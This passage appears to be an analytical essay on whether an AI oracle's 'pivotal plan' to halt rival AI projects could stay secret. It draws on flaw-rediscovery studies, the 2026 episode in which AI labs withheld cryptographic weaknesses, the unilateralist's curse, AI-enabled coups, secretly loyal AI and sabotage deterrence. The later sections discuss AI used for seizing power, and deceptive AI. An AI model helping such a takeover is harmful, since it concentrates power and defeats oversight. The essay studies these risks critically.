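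Six days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It left out how to build the bomb but described several ways of making nuclear fuel that had worked, which showed other countries which approaches were worth trying. A Soviet publisher printed about 30,000 copies in Russian. Nobody can say how much time the Soviet Union saved by seeing the bomb work or by reading the report, because its spies had already told it a great deal.

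### Finding the same software flaw

Software flaws provide more systematic evidence, because people find so many of them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept secret. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year, and fewer than 1 per cent within 90 days. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, reached a much higher figure. It covered about 4,300 flaws in web browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Two or more people found 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year.

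The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ablon and Bogart could detect a rediscovery only when it became public, so a flaw still looked secret if a foreign intelligence service had found it and kept quiet. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports to software developers, including reports that never led to separate public announcements. Many of the flaws they studied came from popular programs whose developers paid for reports, so many people were searching the same code with similar tools. The private group in the RAND study had chosen flaws that it could turn into working exploits, and some of those were probably harder to find.

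Neither figure applies directly to a pivotal plan. Few organisations could look for one, which suggests a lower rate of rediscovery. But those organisations would have strong reasons to look and to hide what they found, so a count like RAND's would miss the rediscoveries that mattered most.

Both studies also predate AI systems that search for flaws. Lang (2026), a cryptography engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported in April that separate groups using AI were finding the same flaws before the first report had become public. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the core of the Linux operating system, was seeing duplicates within days. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. These are developers' impressions, and Bagnall gave no time period,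 so his figure is hard to compare with those from 2017.

The developers were discussing whether it was still worth keeping such flaws secret while they prepared a fix. A contributor to their mailing list, oss-security (2026), argued that secrecy has drawbacks and does little good if an attacker can find the same flaw with the same tool. Bagnall pointed out that AI also makes it easier to write an exploit once a fix is public, which is a reason to release fixes for all affected systems at the same time.

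Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that developers and researchers disclosed 89,749 flaws between January and October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The records named 2.6 times as many finders, most of them for the first time. More searchers should mean more duplicate finds. But the supply of flaws showed no sign of running out, and two people are less likely to find the same flaw when there are many.

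An experiment by the security company AISLE shows how much the chance of rediscovery varies between flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small, cheap models could find 95 flaws that the company's AI system had already discovered. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. When the models first wrote themselves a short briefing on each program, 21 of the flaws were found by every model and 11 by none.

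The researchers had told the models which files to examine, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program. A leaked hint about a pivotal plan's general approach could help a rival in the same way. The rival might then be able to work out the rest with a much less capable AI than the one that wrote the plan.

### How long would a plan stay secret?

A simple calculation shows how rediscovery changes the value of secrecy. Suppose leaks occur at a rate of λ per year, and each of *m* rivals rediscovers the plan at a rate of ρ per year. If these rates are constant and independent, the chance that no outsider has the plan after *t* years is

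*S*(*t*) = exp[−(λ + *m*ρ)*t*],

and the average time until the first outsider gets it is 1 / (λ + *m*ρ).

Fifty holders who each leak the plan at the illustrative rate of 0.2 per cent a year would produce 0.1 leaks a year. With no rivals, the plan would stay secret for ten years on average. Four rivals who each rediscover it at a rate of 0.2 a year would raise the combined rate of leaks and rediscoveries to 0.9 a year and reduce the average to about 1.1 years. The chance of keeping the plan secret for two years would fall from 82 to 17 per cent.

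At these rates, better security achieves little. Even if the owners prevented every leak, the average would rise only to 1.25 years, a gain of about seven weeks. They would do better to act sooner or to prepare defences against the plan.

Fast rediscovery also means that the owners add less to the danger by making the plan. If they had never asked the oracle for it, a rival would have found it after 1.25 years on average. Because the plan exists and can leak, an outsider gets it about seven weeks earlier. In this model, perfect security would always gain the same amount of time that making the plan loses. The table shows how strongly that amount depends on the rivals' rate of rediscovery, with four rivals and 0.1 leaks a year.

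| Rediscovery rate per rival | Average wait if the owners never make the plan | Average wait if they do | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 a year | 25 years | 7.1 years | 17.9 years |
| 0.05 a year | 5 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.2 a year | 1.25 years | 1.1 years | 7 weeks |

If the oracle's owners think rivals are close to finding the same plan, they have less reason to feel guilty about making it, but also less reason to rely on keeping it secret. If they think nobody else could find it for decades, secrecy is very useful, but any leak would be largely their fault. They can't consistently claim both that the plan is safe because only they could have found it and that making it did no harm because others would have found it anyway.

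The calculation assumes that making the plan does not help rivals unless the plan leaks. Gidney's experience suggests this is wrong if rivals learn that the plan exists. If that news tripled each rival's rate to 0.6 a year, the average wait would fall to less than five months. The owners would then have brought the danger forward by about ten months, even though rivals found the plan on their own.

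The model also covers only the time until the first outsider finds the plan. A leak after that could still do a lot of harm, because the plan is more dangerous if ten criminal groups have it than if one careful government does.

### Would an oracle's plan be harder to rediscover?

If only a superhuman oracle could devise the plan, rivals without one might not find it for decades. Their rate of rediscovery would be close to zero, as in the top row of the table, so secrecy would be very valuable, but only until a rival had a similar system.

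Current AI systems do not stay ahead for long. Lbath and colleagues found that models whose weights anyone can download tend to match closed models' scores on security tests about eight months later. In one comparison, the downloadable model GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, while Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, managed 14 per cent. GLM 5.3 came out only four months after Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview. A rival laboratory with its own unreleased models could be closer still. An oracle built on a new method might keep its lead for longer, at least if that method stayed secret too.

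A rival with an equally capable system would still have to ask it for a plan to stop competitors, but researchers have discussed that idea publicly for years. The system might propose a different plan, which would be just as worrying if it were equally powerful. Systems that learn from similar data may also reach the same results, as when OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026.

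The oracle's other work could shorten the lead. The designers of the Scientist AI want it mainly for scientific research, and its owners would presumably publish many of the results. Google's team gave away its main idea in a paper on a different subject, and an oracle's owners could do the same by publishing a discovery that shares an important component with the plan. They could ask the oracle to check each paper for such connections, but every paper they withheld would reduce the oracle's benefit.

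A temporary lead would keep the plan secret for longer. Suppose the four rivals cannot rediscover it for the first eight months, then do so at the same combined rate of 0.8 a year as in the earlier calculation, while leaks continue at 0.1 a year throughout. The average time before an outsider has the plan rises from 1.1 to about 1.7 years. The owners would have a 94 per cent chance of carrying out the plan before any outsider had it if they needed eight months, and a 28 per cent chance if they needed two years.

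## What happened when AI models found a result too dangerous to publish?

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies refused to publish the details, and nobody has reported an attack that used the weaknesses. The danger lies entirely in what the companies know, so this is probably the nearest real example of the problem an oracle's owners would face.

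### From private reports to public warnings

VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to the US government since the summer. They told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another government body, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

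Rumours spread in late November, before any official announcement. Some people believed AI was about to solve P versus NP, a famous computer science problem with large implications for encryption. Cryptographers had just set up a panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, to assess any results from AI systems. On 30 November Anthropic published research on a different kind of cryptography, which seemed at first to explain the rumours.

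On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems, which hold classified information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies wrote that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported the faster move. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted that the NSA had not identified the companies that made the discoveries or the algorithms at risk.

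On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned different algorithms from Anthropic's published research. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The Financial Times reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the discoveries, and the companies confirmed it two days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

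### What the companies disclosed and withheld

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. Programmers therefore cannot remove them by fixing a software bug, as they could with a zero-day. The companies added that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency, and posed no immediate threat to the public.

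OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government would explain whether the findings break an algorithm completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it. The companies also did not say whether they had found the same weakness.

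Outsiders know only that both discoveries happened "in recent months". If both companies found the same thing, the exact dates would provide a rare measurement of how quickly one leading laboratory reproduces another's dangerous result.

The companies restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are strengthening safeguards to stop their models, including models that only their own staff can use, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now, with the most critical systems finishing earlier.

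Official deadlines are much later. An executive order that President Trump signed in June requires US agencies to convert their most important systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of cryptography, and everything else by 2035. Britain wants its highest-priority systems converted by the end of 2030. The companies may be hurrying because they consider the weaknesses serious, but they are also obvious targets for foreign spies and can probably replace their systems faster than a government can. The NCSC, which also knew about the discovery, left its timetable unchanged.

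### Two results that Anthropic published

Anthropic had already published several attacks on cryptography that its models helped to find, and two of them are useful comparisons. The first was on HAWK, a digital signature method and a candidate for a US post-quantum standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the field, had found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

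Anthropic published its full method for attacking HAWK, including demonstration code, and announced the result on NIST's public mailing list at the same time. It had told HAWK's designers in June and had shared advance copies of the work with the US government and industry. Publication put nobody at risk, because no working system relied on HAWK. It also helped the competition do its job of finding flaws in candidates before anyone adopts them. Experts had, for example, completely broken an earlier candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop.

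The second result, published on 30 November, was a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and the main post-quantum standards rely on lattice problems that seem too hard for any computer to solve. Anthropic's attack works on certain lattices with extra structure and needs a quantum computer. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic showed the results to the Cryptography Incident Review Group and the US government before publishing them. The reviewers found that the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical.

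The table compares these results with the unpublished ones.

| Finding | Do working systems use the affected method? | Could someone exploit it now? | Who saw it before the public? | What is public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack (July) | No | Only against test versions with small keys | HAWK's designers, academics, government and industry | The full method and code |
| Lattice attack (November) | Yes, increasingly | No, because it needs an enormous quantum computer | Outside cryptographers and government | The papers |
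| Unnamed weaknesses (December) | Yes | Officials see no immediate threat, but the strength is secret | Government and at least one other company | That they exist, and their general nature |

The lattice result shows that publishing an attack on a method in use can be acceptable if the attack is hopelessly impractical. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026), written before the government's warning, Bruce Schneier made a similar distinction between results that astonish cryptographers and results that would let someone read other people's messages.

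Whitehouse said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the December weaknesses and that the threat would remain "the domain of national security", which seems to leave open the possibility that a state could exploit them. Officials have not described the weaknesses as hopelessly impractical to exploit.

Anthropic ended its report on HAWK by asking what researchers should do if a model found an attack that would immediately affect real systems. It called for academics, governments and industry to work out an answer together. According to VandeHei, the private talks about more sensitive work began that same summer, so the companies and officials had to make decisions before any procedure had been agreed.

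### Speculation, mixed messages and market losses

The government's two statements of 2 December seemed to conflict. The NSA described a "significant threat to cryptographic systems" in its own release, but in the joint statement it denied that there was an immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

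Both statements can be true. Foreign intelligence services are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, so an attack that becomes practical in five years could expose secrets that people send today. Many readers missed this distinction. The headline of *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) went well beyond what the agency had announced.

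Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal" and that he could not give details. He advised people to assume that anything protected by RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk, as Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and described the upgrade as a strategic priority, not an emergency.

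Others tried to work out the secret from the official advice. The NSA had published a list of encryption methods that operators should find and remove. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from that list that the hidden discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" in a different sense from most people. Soghoian (2026) collected these guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and cautioned that they might be wrong.

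Valsorda's reasoning illustrates Bostrom's attention hazard. Officials who tell people to stop using a method may also show attackers where to look. But the list is weak evidence in this case, because the NSA had never approved any of those methods for national security systems. The agency may only have been enforcing its existing rules.

The speculation coincided with heavy losses for holders of cryptocurrencies, most of which depend on elliptic curves. The price of one bitcoin fell 29 per cent, from a peak of $61,243 on 1 December to $43,303 on 5 December (Berkowitz, *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*, 2026). A market analyst, James Butterfill, attributed much of the selling on 3 December to fears about cryptography (Inquisitr, *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning*, 2026). The announcements may not explain the whole fall. Shares in cybersecurity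 companies rose. Anyone who knew when the warning was coming could have profited without revealing any of the secret.

By the end of the week, the government and the companies were coordinating their statements. An unnamed US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, in *The world is not ending* (2026), that bank accounts were safe and nobody needed to hoard food. The joint statement lifted bitcoin by about $1,400 within three minutes, but the gain was gone by mid-afternoon.

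Google had proved that its withheld circuits were real, but OpenAI and Anthropic offered no proof of their findings. A proof might not have reassured anyone, because people wanted to know that the weaknesses were not yet dangerous, and proving that an attack exists does not show how far someone else could improve it.

### Should the companies have said more?

The main argument for withholding the details, which Google also gave for withholding its circuits, is that defenders could not fix the weakness quickly. Secrecy also protects messages that spies have already recorded. Upgrading a system protects only its future messages, so anyone who learns the method and has the means to use it could still decrypt the old recordings. The method is therefore worth keeping secret until the information in those recordings has lost its value, which may be long after the upgrade.

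The case for fuller disclosure comes mainly from Christopher Soghoian, who writes about privacy and national security. He expects frightened organisations to rush their upgrades, which would cost more than a planned change and could shut down important systems. As he understood it, the experts who could correct false rumours had promised to keep quiet and would lose access to further information if they spoke. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, issued one short statement on 3 December. In it, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised earlier deadlines for retiring the old ones, but did not mention the private discoveries.

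Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. If so, an earlier warning could have prevented the rush. He offers no evidence that the agency knew, and says that only people with access to classified information can know. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as "new" is slight evidence that it didn't, although an American agency might not tell even a close ally everything. Either way, Soghoian thinks that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in such decisions, and that the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics.

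A compromise would have been to name the affected algorithms and keep the method secret. Operators could then have dealt with the most exposed systems first, but other researchers would have gained a hint, as they did when Google announced its circuits. How much protection secrecy still provides depends on whether the guesses are right. If they are, capable attackers already know where to look, while ordinary operators remain uncertain. If they are wrong, attackers and some defenders may be looking in the wrong place because nobody has corrected them.

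### Should the research continue?

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports responsible disclosure of discoveries but opposes slowing legitimate research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She also supports closer cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and she sees AI as a powerful new way to make such attempts. She doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a handful of laboratories, so a halt would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

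The article discloses that Goldwasser has a business interest in the subject, as a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products. OpenAI and Anthropic, which cited her in their joint statement, have a more direct interest in avoiding restrictions on their own research.

The government seems less convinced. Wheatley (2026) reported on 7 December, in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, that the NSA is considering tighter restrictions besides asking for a pause. VandeHei also reported that the agency had privately "rejected or pulled back" some leading models. interstice (2026), who reposted his article on the forum LessWrong, highlighted this detail.

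The disagreement depends largely on how close foreign laboratories are to finding the weaknesses themselves. If they would do so within a few months anyway, a pause in the United States mostly deprives defenders of a warning. If they would need many years, an American laboratory's files may be the easiest place to get an attack, and the research creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. The separate discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic give some support to Goldwasser's view, but both are leading American companies with similar technology, so their discoveries are weaker evidence about laboratories that are further behind.

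Although the two companies defend the research, they are also making it harder for their models to develop new attacks. They say they test the models' abilities in cryptography so that defenders have time to act, but they have not explained where testing ends and developing an attack begins. An oracle's owners would face the same problem if they wanted to know whether it could write a pivotal plan, since the surest test would be to ask for one.

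### How closely does the case resemble a pivotal plan?

The findings were sensitive as soon as they existed, so the companies had to restrict access and inform the government even though no model had attacked anything. Using a non-agentic AI would not have avoided the problem, because a true answer about how to break a cryptographic method is dangerous whatever system produces it. The researchers were measuring what their models could do, not looking for a weapon, and an oracle's owners might similarly end up with a dangerous text after asking an ordinary scientific question.

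More people also learned of the findings before anyone had used them. Officials in several US agencies, their British counterparts and at least one other technology company all learned something about them, each for a good reason. Checking a result can bring in more people too. In Anthropic's July research, two staff members took nearly a month to convince themselves that a separate attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, was correct. The owners of an honest oracle might need less checking, but they would still have to persuade the people who would carry out the plan.

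One large difference is that a defence against the weaknesses already existed. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. The government could therefore tell everyone how to protect themselves without describing the attack. If an oracle invented a new kind of weapon, its owners might have no protection to recommend.

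OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted the weaknesses to become useless. Every organisation that replaces its old cryptography makes the secret less dangerous, so the two competitors could issue a joint warning and encourage everyone to act on it. The owners of a pivotal plan could not issue such a warning without ruining the plan. If the plan relied on breaking widely used cryptography, warning hospitals and banks would also warn the rival AI projects, possibly including the company that had found the same break.

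The public still doesn't know how serious the weaknesses are. If they make an attack slightly easier but still infeasible, the case mainly shows how much disruption a vague warning can cause. If they would let a well-equipped state read traffic that people consider secure, the companies are holding something close to one component of a pivotal plan. The details stayed out of public view from the summer until at least early December, which is too short a time to show that such a secret can last the years a full replacement would take.

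## Is the plan dangerous even if its text never leaks?

Even if the owners keep their plan secret and nobody rediscovers it, the people entitled to read it could misuse it. A rival that knew only that the plan existed might also attack before the owners could carry it out.

### Misuse by authorised holders

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that an oracle would be a source of great power even if it worked exactly as intended. It could give its operators a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let them dominate everyone else. They might have no legitimate claim to that power and might not use it for the common good. An oracle leaves every decision to people. Bostrom thought an AI that acted independently would be less exposed to this danger, because its operators could not hijack it once it was running.

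The people behind the plan may mean to use it only against dangerous AI projects, but they will not control it for ever. A faction could push them out, a new chief executive could take over, or a government could seize the plan in the name of national security. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts how the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw a weapon's purpose change in this way. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, and this set off Britain's own project. He later left the Manhattan Project, deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. The United States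 bombed Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

The holders of a pivotal plan could also use it against other targets. A method that can shut down a well-guarded laboratory against its government's wishes could probably shut down an opposition party's computers or an army's communications. A thief might fail for lack of tacit knowledge, but the holders already have the trained staff, the equipment and the oracle.

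Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group with powerful AI might succeed where earlier plotters failed. Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI can do their work, a leader no longer needs their consent. The report warns about AI workforces that obey only an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. The last of these risks is the closest to a pivotal plan. A few people with sole use of the best AI could design weapons, plan strategy and hack computers far better than anyone who opposed them.

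A successful pivotal act could make that access exclusive, since the rival projects it stopped might have been the only organisations able to resist the plan's owners. Even owners who followed the plan exactly could therefore gain the kind of power that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Davidson's team recommends sharing capabilities among several independent bodies, which is hard to do while stopping every other project. A plan that left other projects running under inspection would concentrate power much less.

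A plan is also more dangerous if it needs few workers. Thousands of engineers can refuse to help with a coup, but a leader who needs only a handful of programmers has far fewer people to persuade or replace.

### One holder acting alone

Someone who holds the plan can do great harm without wanting power. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe what they call the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several well-meaning people can each take some step without the others' agreement. Whoever has the highest opinion of the step will take it, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated its value. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

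Suppose that carrying out a pivotal plan now would do more harm than good. Each of *n* holders has a complete copy and a probability *p* of mistakenly deciding to go ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each holder has a 5 per cent chance of acting alone, the chance that at least one does is 23 per cent with five holders and 64 per cent with twenty. Each holder's error rate could easily be higher if the plan is only moderately harmful. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, each person estimates a step's value with some random error, and the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the step worthwhile, and among four people the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about even.

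The same formula applies to a holder who decides to publish the plan. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a small elite. They pieced together the mechanism and published it, although they accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb.

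The holders of an oracle's plan would probably not make fully independent mistakes. If they all consulted the same honest oracle, they would agree on many of the facts, so adding more holders would raise the risk more slowly than the formula implies. They could still disagree about values, which no forecast would settle. For example, one holder might accept a 10 per cent chance of war to prevent an AI catastrophe, while another might not.

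People who understand the unilateralist's curse can partly correct for it by acting only when their estimate of a step's value is high enough. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this threshold in a model where the step's value and the errors in judging it both vary at random. The threshold is zero if only one person can act, 0.54 standard deviations if two can, and about 1 if four can. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that many people wrongly treat the curse as affecting everyone who can act alone, however carefully they reason. But a holder of the plan needs to know roughly how many others there are to choose the right threshold, which is harder if the project hides its list of holders from its own staff.

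A majority vote would help more. If five holders each have a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the plan, the chance that at least three of them do so is only about 0.1 per cent. However, a holder with a complete copy could lose the vote and carry out the plan anyway. If the rule is instead that everyone must agree, a single mistaken holder can block a plan that should go ahead.

Sometimes a person who acts alone is right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites such history against deferring to the group, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly favour deference. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have discouraged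 too many people from acting alone in the past. Whether it is right to act alone on a pivotal plan depends on what the person does. Exposing colleagues who are preparing a coup can do a lot of good without revealing how the plan works, but carrying out the plan alone may do irreversible harm.

### The danger of having very few holders

Having fewer holders weakens the curse, but it also leaves fewer people to object if the others abuse the plan. Suppose each holder has a 30 per cent chance of going along with an abuse, and anyone who refuses can expose it. The table compares the risk that every holder goes along with the risk that somebody acts alone by mistake, again at 5 per cent per holder. Both percentages are illustrative.

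| Holders | Chance that at least one mistakenly acts alone | Chance that nobody objects to an abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 64% | Almost zero |

On these assumptions, three holders are much safer than one, while going from five to twenty adds a lot of danger and almost no protection. The last column is too optimistic because it depends on the holders deciding independently, and a leader who wanted to abuse the plan would choose them for their loyalty. Twenty loyal deputies might offer little more protection than one. Holders who refuse also need somewhere to take their complaint, such as a court or a parliamentary committee that can stop the abuse without publishing the plan.

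### How an intention to use the plan could provoke rivals

Rivals may fear the plan whether or not its holders are trustworthy. Andrew Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that an AI company does damage merely by intending to shut down its competitors by force. He had in mind hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, mass media campaigns and threats. In his account, the damage begins years before the company can do any of these things:

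- The company hires people who can tolerate a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world, so other institutions stop trusting it.
- As the team grows, its members begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan.
- Staff who leave take news of the intention with them. Competitors then fear for their property, and even for their physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks.
- If the company finally gets a powerful technology, it feels pressure to use it before anyone can respond.

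Using an oracle would not answer this objection. Critch considers it risky to have an AI "carry out or even prescribe" such an intervention. He worries partly that the AI might be deceptive, which an honest oracle rules out, but rivals could not easily tell that it was honest.

His alternative is for a company to show influential outsiders what its AI can do before it becomes powerful enough to stop everyone else. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. In the comments on his essay, one critic replied that telling the United Nations to act is useless to someone who has no way to persuade it. Others pointed out that governments had not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although that risk is much easier to understand than the risk from AI. Some doubted that a company's intentions would make much difference, since AI companies already have many reasons to race.

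These critics are right that Critch lists the costs of planning a pivotal act without showing that they outweigh the benefits. The costs are also predictions that he could not check against a real case, because, as he noted with relief, the successful AI companies did not seem to share the philosophy he was criticising. Even so, a rumour of the plan could set off the fear he describes, whether the plan was good or bad.

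Foreign governments may not distinguish a company's plans from those of its own government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military analysts treated its success as a sign of American state power. Those analysts would presumably be more alarmed by a plan to shut down Chinese laboratories.

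### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this fear as a deterrent. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would begin with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres. Since every state would expect this, none should make the attempt. The proposal also calls for better communication between rivals, ways to verify what each is doing, and data centres built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

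A pivotal plan would be an obvious target for such sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that pursuing total dominance through superintelligent AI can count as an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. The owners of a pivotal plan might want only to prevent a catastrophe, but a government about to lose its AI projects would have little reason to distinguish that from a bid for dominance.

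MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

*V*\* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π.

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is the loss from making the attempt. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, a strike with a 50 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 120. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, the prize must be worth at least 1,000. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore give both sides a strong reason to wait.

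The paper assumes that this protection disappears in a race for advanced AI, because the winner would dominate the loser completely. A rival facing a pivotal plan might reason the same way and conclude that it had to act before the plan succeeded. But the assumption may be wrong. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that countries could probably protect their nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate even if they had fallen behind in AI. A state confident that it could retaliate would not need to act early.

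### When would a rival strike first?

Patell and Guest model the rival's choice as a game. One country expects AI to give it a decisive advantage, and only that country knows whether it would use the advantage to threaten its rival's survival. The rival can fight now, which would harm both sides, or wait and risk the worst outcome. It has reason to strike first if its expected loss from waiting is greater than its loss from attacking.

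A pivotal plan adds a further loss, because even restrained owners would stop the rival's AI projects. The condition for striking first can then be written as

*w*(*A* + *hL*) > *C*,

where

- *w* is the chance that the plan works if nobody interferes,
- *A* is what the rival loses when its AI projects stop,
- *h* is the chance that the owners go on to threaten its survival,
- *L* is the further loss if they do, and
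- *C* is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation.

Suppose the rival thinks that the plan has a 50 per cent chance of working and that the owners have a 30 per cent chance of abusing their success. If *A* is 10, *L* is 100 and *C* is 10, the expected loss from waiting is 20, so the rival attacks. If the owners can convince it that the chance of abuse is 5 per cent, the expected loss falls to 7.5, so it waits.

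Reassurance would not be enough, however, if the rival valued its AI projects at 25 instead of 10. It would attack even if it were certain that the owners would do nothing more than stop those projects, because half of 25 is still more than 10. The owners cannot promise to leave the projects alone without giving up the plan. They could compensate the rival, for example by sharing the benefits of safe AI, but the rival would have to trust that promise too.

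The condition also assumes that an attack would succeed. If the attack has only a 40 per cent chance of stopping the plan, it prevents 40 per cent of the expected loss. In the original example that is 8 out of 20, less than what the rival would lose by attacking, so the rival waits.

A real attack might well fail. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* that sabotage usually only delays a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the simulation exercises Abecassis has seen, even unrestricted spying, cyberattacks and missile strikes never halted AI development. A written plan would be even harder to destroy. Bombing the oracle's data centre would not erase copies kept elsewhere, so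 an attacker would probably have to target the factories, computers or people needed to carry out the plan.

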